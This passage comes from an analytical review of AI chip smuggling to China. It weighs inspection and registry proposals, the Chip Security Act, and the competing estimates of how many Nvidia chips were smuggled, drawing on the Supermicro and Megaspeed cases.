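| Cameras and scanners | 30 offices × $20,000 ÷ 5 years | $0.12 million |
| Inspections | 500 × $200 | $0.1 million |
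| Total | | $10.92 million |

Staff account for 91% of the total. The estimate covers three people in a central office and one in each of the 30 field offices, each budgeted at a little over twice the average BIS salary of $141,000 to cover overheads. "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" compares this with BIS's newest programme, which had 114 posts for $37.6 million. At that rate, 33 posts would cost $10.9 million. The comparison supports the cost per person, but gives little indication of whether one person per office would be enough.

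The itemized costs of an inspection are $50 each for shipping the chip, shipping a replacement and staff time, which add up to $150 rather than $200. At 500 inspections the difference is only $25,000. The discrepancy is larger for the full programme, which Fist and Grunewald say could inspect 30,000 chips a year for $10–12 million. That sum pays for the capacity to inspect that many chips, but carrying out all 30,000 inspections at $200 each would bring the total to about $16.8 million.

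### Surveillance and business costs

Grunewald and Aird expected cloud companies and other owners to object to central monitoring. They replied that controlled chips belong almost entirely to large companies rather than individuals, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already collects annual reports on some devices containing radioactive material. These points address concerns about personal privacy better than concerns about commercial or national secrets. The US government would learn from a registry how much computing power foreign companies hold, which Grunewald and Aird count as one of the benefits.

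The CNAS paper argues that big vendors already track their products in software and would each need about one full-time employee to report to BIS. That estimate leaves out the owners, who would have to pull chips out of working machines. For them, the paper compares inspections with ordinary breakdowns. Out of every 2,000 chips, a data centre would send one a year for inspection and lose about 100 to hardware failure, or 13 on Nvidia's most favourable figure. The figure of 100 is extrapolated from an older supercomputer, whose processors failed about five times as often as their specifications implied. Unlike replacing a broken chip, inspection also takes a working one out of use. Even so, one swap a year per 2,000 chips is a light burden.

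Grunewald and Aird also considered whether stricter enforcement would damage relations with China. They thought it would not, reasoning that governments accept the policing of smuggling as legitimate, but noted that a reviewer who knew more about China disagreed.

### From posting chips to locating them

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist had changed their approach. They kept the idea behind the registry by proposing that companies notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership, but their six recommendations do not include random inspections. They want chip designers to add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and they want BIS to require that proof before owners can import more chips. The IAPS report had not recommended location tracking in 2023. It described tracking as a "more severe alternative" to a reporting requirement, and said tracking might become necessary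 if a few chips were ever enough to build a dangerous model. Location tracking could cover far more chips than random inspections, and it shifts most of the work from BIS to chip companies and their customers.

The remaining recommendations are stricter screening by chip companies and distributors, more help from the intelligence agencies, a bigger BIS budget, and rewards for whistleblowers combined with lawsuits that private individuals could bring on the government's behalf.

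Nvidia now has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because it is a service for customers, it does not by itself give BIS any proof.

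People disagree about whether chip makers could go further. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him the opposite in private, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

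### The Chip Security Act

Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, the bill that comes closest to the authors' proposals. Lawmakers introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill became more flexible over time. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export. Under the version of March 2026, the mechanism can also be physical, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the text at length. Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have a year to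 require the mechanisms, up from 180 days, and could choose which kinds to accept. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. This matters because the sampling formula's result is meaningless if owners know which chips BIS will ask for.

Rehman also points to a section that lets the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This is nearly the same as the registry proposed in the 2023 paper, except that it is optional.

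The bill would cost the government much less than the inspection programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need 10 more employees and $12 million over 2026–2031, compared with 33 employees and nearly $11 million a year in the CNAS paper. The 10 employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The budget office expects companies to have ready access to the information they must supply, much as Grunewald and Aird argued. But its figures leave out what businesses would spend on security mechanisms required under an export licence, because it does not count those as a new mandate.

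The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. In November, Newsroom America listed it as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills, probably the same three. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed.

### Licences, foreign checks and money

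US licensing policy went further than Fist and Grunewald had suggested for large exports. They wanted BIS to normally approve licences, possibly with a single review per customer, if the seller took steps such as visiting the buyer's premises. Grunewald and Aird mention thresholds of 100 or 1,000 chips, which would have covered a cloud front's bulk orders but could have missed shell companies buying about 100 chips a year each. They also suggested case-by-case licences for likely reexport countries, and BIS's rule of November 2026 is closer to that idea. According to the Congressional Budget Office, licence applications for advanced chips now have no presumption of approval.

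That rule covers four of the countries that Fist and Grunewald had hoped would run their own checks. They had suggested using trade agreements to persuade such countries, but Grunewald and Aird warned that this could take years. The 2025 recommendations do not include checks by foreign governments.

BIS did not get the extra $57 million on the schedule proposed in the 2023 paper. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal year 2023 and still $191 million in June 2025, when Grunewald and Fist published their update, so inflation had reduced its value. They backed the White House's request to Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase and more than twice the rise they had proposed in 2023. The Chip Security Act would not provide the missing money, since BIS could hire the 10 extra employees only if Congress funded them separately.

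### Influence or resemblance

The authors had access to policymakers through their memo and their consultations with officials, but there is no documented link between that access and a particular law or rule. No citation of the 2023 publications or the 2025 update has turned up in the Chip Security Act, the budget office's estimate or the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement on its vote, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bills seldom cite research, so the lack of citations is weak evidence against influence, but the only evidence for influence is the resemblance between the proposals and the legislation.

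The dates make the resemblance even weaker evidence of influence. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act four weeks before the 2025 update recommended location verification, and the update cites a Senate whistleblower bill from that April. The authors may have shared both ideas privately before then, but in the public record the bills came first. On licensing, Grunewald and Aird noted that the US government had already told Nvidia by August 2023 that it would restrict sales to some customers outside China and Russia, including in parts of the Middle East. The optional record of chip locations is the closest match to a 2023 proposal, but Congress and BIS could have copied it from the old computer reporting rule.

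The final push in Congress had a more immediate cause. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links it to the national security scandal around Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Scott first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, the day Huang was due to appear before Scott's committee.

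## How the estimate compares with later ones

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist had far more evidence than in 2023. Reporters had found brokers in China selling hundreds or thousands of controlled chips at a time, mostly H100s. In their 2025 update, they estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, gives a larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That total would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

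### Press reports and online listings

Grunewald and Fist count six news outlets with evidence of large-scale smuggling, including the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times. One broker had reportedly handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, and another a $103 million order. Singapore had arrested three people in a case involving $390 million of AI servers. A Chinese start-up founder guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s. The individual deals add up to far fewer than 140,000 chips, so the estimate depends on how one extrapolates from them.

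The authors also searched Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, three Chinese sites where people sell electronics, for H100s and H200s, and checked the results by hand. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This appears to be the source of the update's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. The figure is weak because only some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, and the calculation applies their average to every listing on all three sites. Sellers can also exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice. In addition, the figure estimates stock on one date rather than a year's imports. Grunewald and Fist think that at least some listings are fake or offer counterfeits, but also that the largest deals never appear online.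 They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the data can support little more than that.

### Which model produced the 140,000

A note on the CNAS web page describes a simulation of the two routes from the 2023 paper, shell companies and cloud fronts. Epoch AI describes the same estimate as the number of sellers in China multiplied by the chips each one sells. The update's methodological appendix reconciles the two descriptions. Grunewald and Fist kept the shell-company route but counted sellers in China instead of foreign distributors. They gave a 75% chance that this was the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that cloud fronts operated alongside it, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

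For the number of sellers they used a range of 38 to 150. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70, their own search found a similar number, and they assumed that the truth could be half or double that. For sales they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale give:

√(38 × 150) × √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

By a rough calculation, adding the one-in-five chance of cloud fronts raises the median to between 130,000 and 140,000. So the published figure follows from the listed inputs, unlike the 2023 shell-company figure.

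The estimate depends most on how many chips each seller is assumed to sell. According to the authors, press reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. They put that figure at the bottom of their range rather than in the middle because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more. If each of 75 sellers sold only 200 chips, the total would be 15,000, about a ninth of the published median. The authors have a reasonable argument, since a few big brokers could account for most of the trade, but this choice largely decides whether the estimate is in the tens of thousands or above 100,000.

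The number of sellers is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal's reporters reached only 25 of the 70, and 25 sellers at the midpoint volume would sell 39,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist allow for sellers who have no real goods or who run several storefronts, but they do not mention correcting for chips that one broker sells to another, which would count twice.

Epoch AI also thinks the model's interval is unrealistically wide because the simulation draws one average sales figure and applies it to all sellers at once. Drawing a separate figure for every seller would make the interval too narrow, so Epoch AI chose an approach in between.

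### Counting at both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful trade and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from diversion and once from resale. For diversion, it listed a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips. It lowered that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For resale, it used the CNAS ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find.

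| Side | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging makes extreme results rarer, so the combined interval starts higher than either estimate's own interval. The added precision is real only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated.

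### Supermicro: from dollars to chips

Two cases account for more than 80% of the chips on the diversion list. The larger case involves servers made by Supermicro, a US company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a manager in the company's Taiwan office. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

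The Justice Department's announcement doesn't include the number of chips. Epoch AI converted the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. Epoch assumed half were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 80,000 chips are equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

At the same price, the $510 million would be about 16,000 chips. The other 64,000 are based on the indictment's broader statement that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

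Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the manager has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's guilty plea to conspiracy is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

### Megaspeed: from missing to smuggled

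Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI listed the difference, 50,000 chips, as its figure for Megaspeed. The chips that Nvidia did not find could be in storage, in transit or at another site, so Epoch AI's simulation uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China.

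The Megaspeed case has since grown but has not produced a better estimate. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.

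Singapore is investigating too. Its prime minister said an earlier inquiry into Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A credible count could confirm or rule out the 50,000, though Megaspeed is paying for it.

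### The detection rate

The diversion estimate depends more on how much smuggling goes undetected than on either case. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% is detected, which means three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. It had no data on the detection rate for chip smuggling, and drew partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

With Supermicro and Megaspeed at the middle of their ranges, a rough calculation gives a total of about 191,000 H100-equivalents for the listed cases. Epoch AI also assumed that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to 153,000.

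| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The result at 25% is somewhat above Epoch AI's median of 530,000, perhaps because the simulation also discounts the smaller cases.

Epoch AI gives the upper bound of the detection rate as 80% in its main text and 60% in a footnote. The simulation probably used 60%, because the footnote's median of 24.5% is the midpoint between 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale. With an upper bound of 80%, the midpoint would be about 28%. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

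### The 2023 figures against the later ones

"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" gives its estimate in chips, so this comparison also uses chip counts. Using H100-equivalents would exaggerate the gap, because about half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 are Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI also reports an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, which the table includes.

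| Year | Estimate | Median, in chips | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 CNAS paper, as its authors later recalled it | 12,500 | None given |
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 (90%) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 (90%) |
| 2025 | Grunewald and Aird | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 (90%) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 (90%) |

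The later medians for 2024 are 11 to 14 times the recalled figure. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's and lies outside their interval. Their distribution gave about a 5% chance of more than 110,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and less than a 2% chance of more than 280,000.

Even without the later models, the 2023 estimate looks low. The $510 million in the Supermicro indictment corresponds to about 16,000 chips in a few weeks, nearly three times the 5,500 that Grunewald and Aird expected for all of 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. The two figures may include some of the same chips, and no court has yet tested the quantity in the indictment. But the 2023 estimate was too low if the true number was at least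 half of either figure.

The 2023 figures were conditional on a concerted effort by China-linked actors. Grunewald and Fist say later reporting shows that such an effort "is indeed underway", but the reports they cite mostly describe private brokers and commercial buyers. It is less clear whether the Chinese state supports or tolerates them. If it does neither, the 2023 estimate was a worse forecast than the table suggests, because smugglers without state backing would have exceeded a figure that assumed it.

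Fist and Grunewald thought smuggling was small in 2023 and expected it to grow. Epoch AI says this prediction appears to have come true. The companies blacklisted with Megaspeed are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which the paper had listed as likely reexport countries.

Grunewald and Aird's guess that smugglers might use cloud companies was also a good one. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it closely resembles the cloud front they described. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist gave that route only a one-in-five chance of having been important in 2024, because journalists had mostly written about small sellers. Bulk purchases by single companies now dominate the list of alleged cases.

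### Why the 2023 figures were low

Grunewald and Aird's inputs for cloud fronts show one specific error. They guessed that two fronts would operate at a time, each buying 8,000 chips a year. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases appear to involve two different buyers, but each bought around 40,000 chips a year or more. Putting 40,000 into the 2023 calculation gives:

2 × 40,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 63,000 chips

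That is five times the original result. "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" used a range for order sizes that went up to 60,000, so it allowed for purchases this big but treated them as unlikely. It also set its overall estimate well below the 14,000 from the cloud-front simulation.

Export controls also tightened. After October 2023, Chinese buyers could no longer count on the A800 and H800 as legal substitutes. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which the US government restricted in April 2025. By June 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training AI models as the best legal one, according to Grunewald and Fist. Chinese buyers therefore had much more reason to turn to smugglers. This explains only part of the error. A stronger motive makes a serious smuggling attempt more likely, but the 2023 paper already assumed such an attempt and underestimated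 how large a successful one would be.

### How independent the later estimates are

Three later estimates roughly agree, but they share much of their evidence, which makes their agreement less convincing. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI took its resale inputs for 2024 from the CNAS model, and it thanks Fist, Grunewald and Zakaria for their feedback. If the CNAS range for sales per seller is too high, all three estimates are too high.

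Epoch AI's diversion-based estimate is a better check because it starts from court cases and company-level reporting. Its median is within about 30% of the resale-based estimate's. But each estimate's interval spans roughly a factor of ten, so the intervals would probably have overlapped even if one estimate were badly wrong.

Nvidia has not accepted that smuggling is a failure of its own controls. It says it insists that customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade would be a burden on its business. After a separate indictment in March 2026 over an alleged plan to send servers to China through Thailand, the company said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This is a fair reason not to count attempts as smuggled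 chips, and Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. But it is weak evidence about chips that smugglers obtain through server makers and brokers.

In the update, Grunewald and Fist cite Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as evidence of smuggling, because it is far more than the local AI industry could explain. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore for billing and that chips shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue, a response that Grunewald and Fist mention only in a note. If Nvidia is right, the 18% is poor evidence of smuggling, but the estimate of 140,000 does not depend on it.

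New cases have appeared since Epoch AI's estimate. Constantin reports that in early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. At the price per chip implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figure, those servers would contain nearly 10,000 chips.
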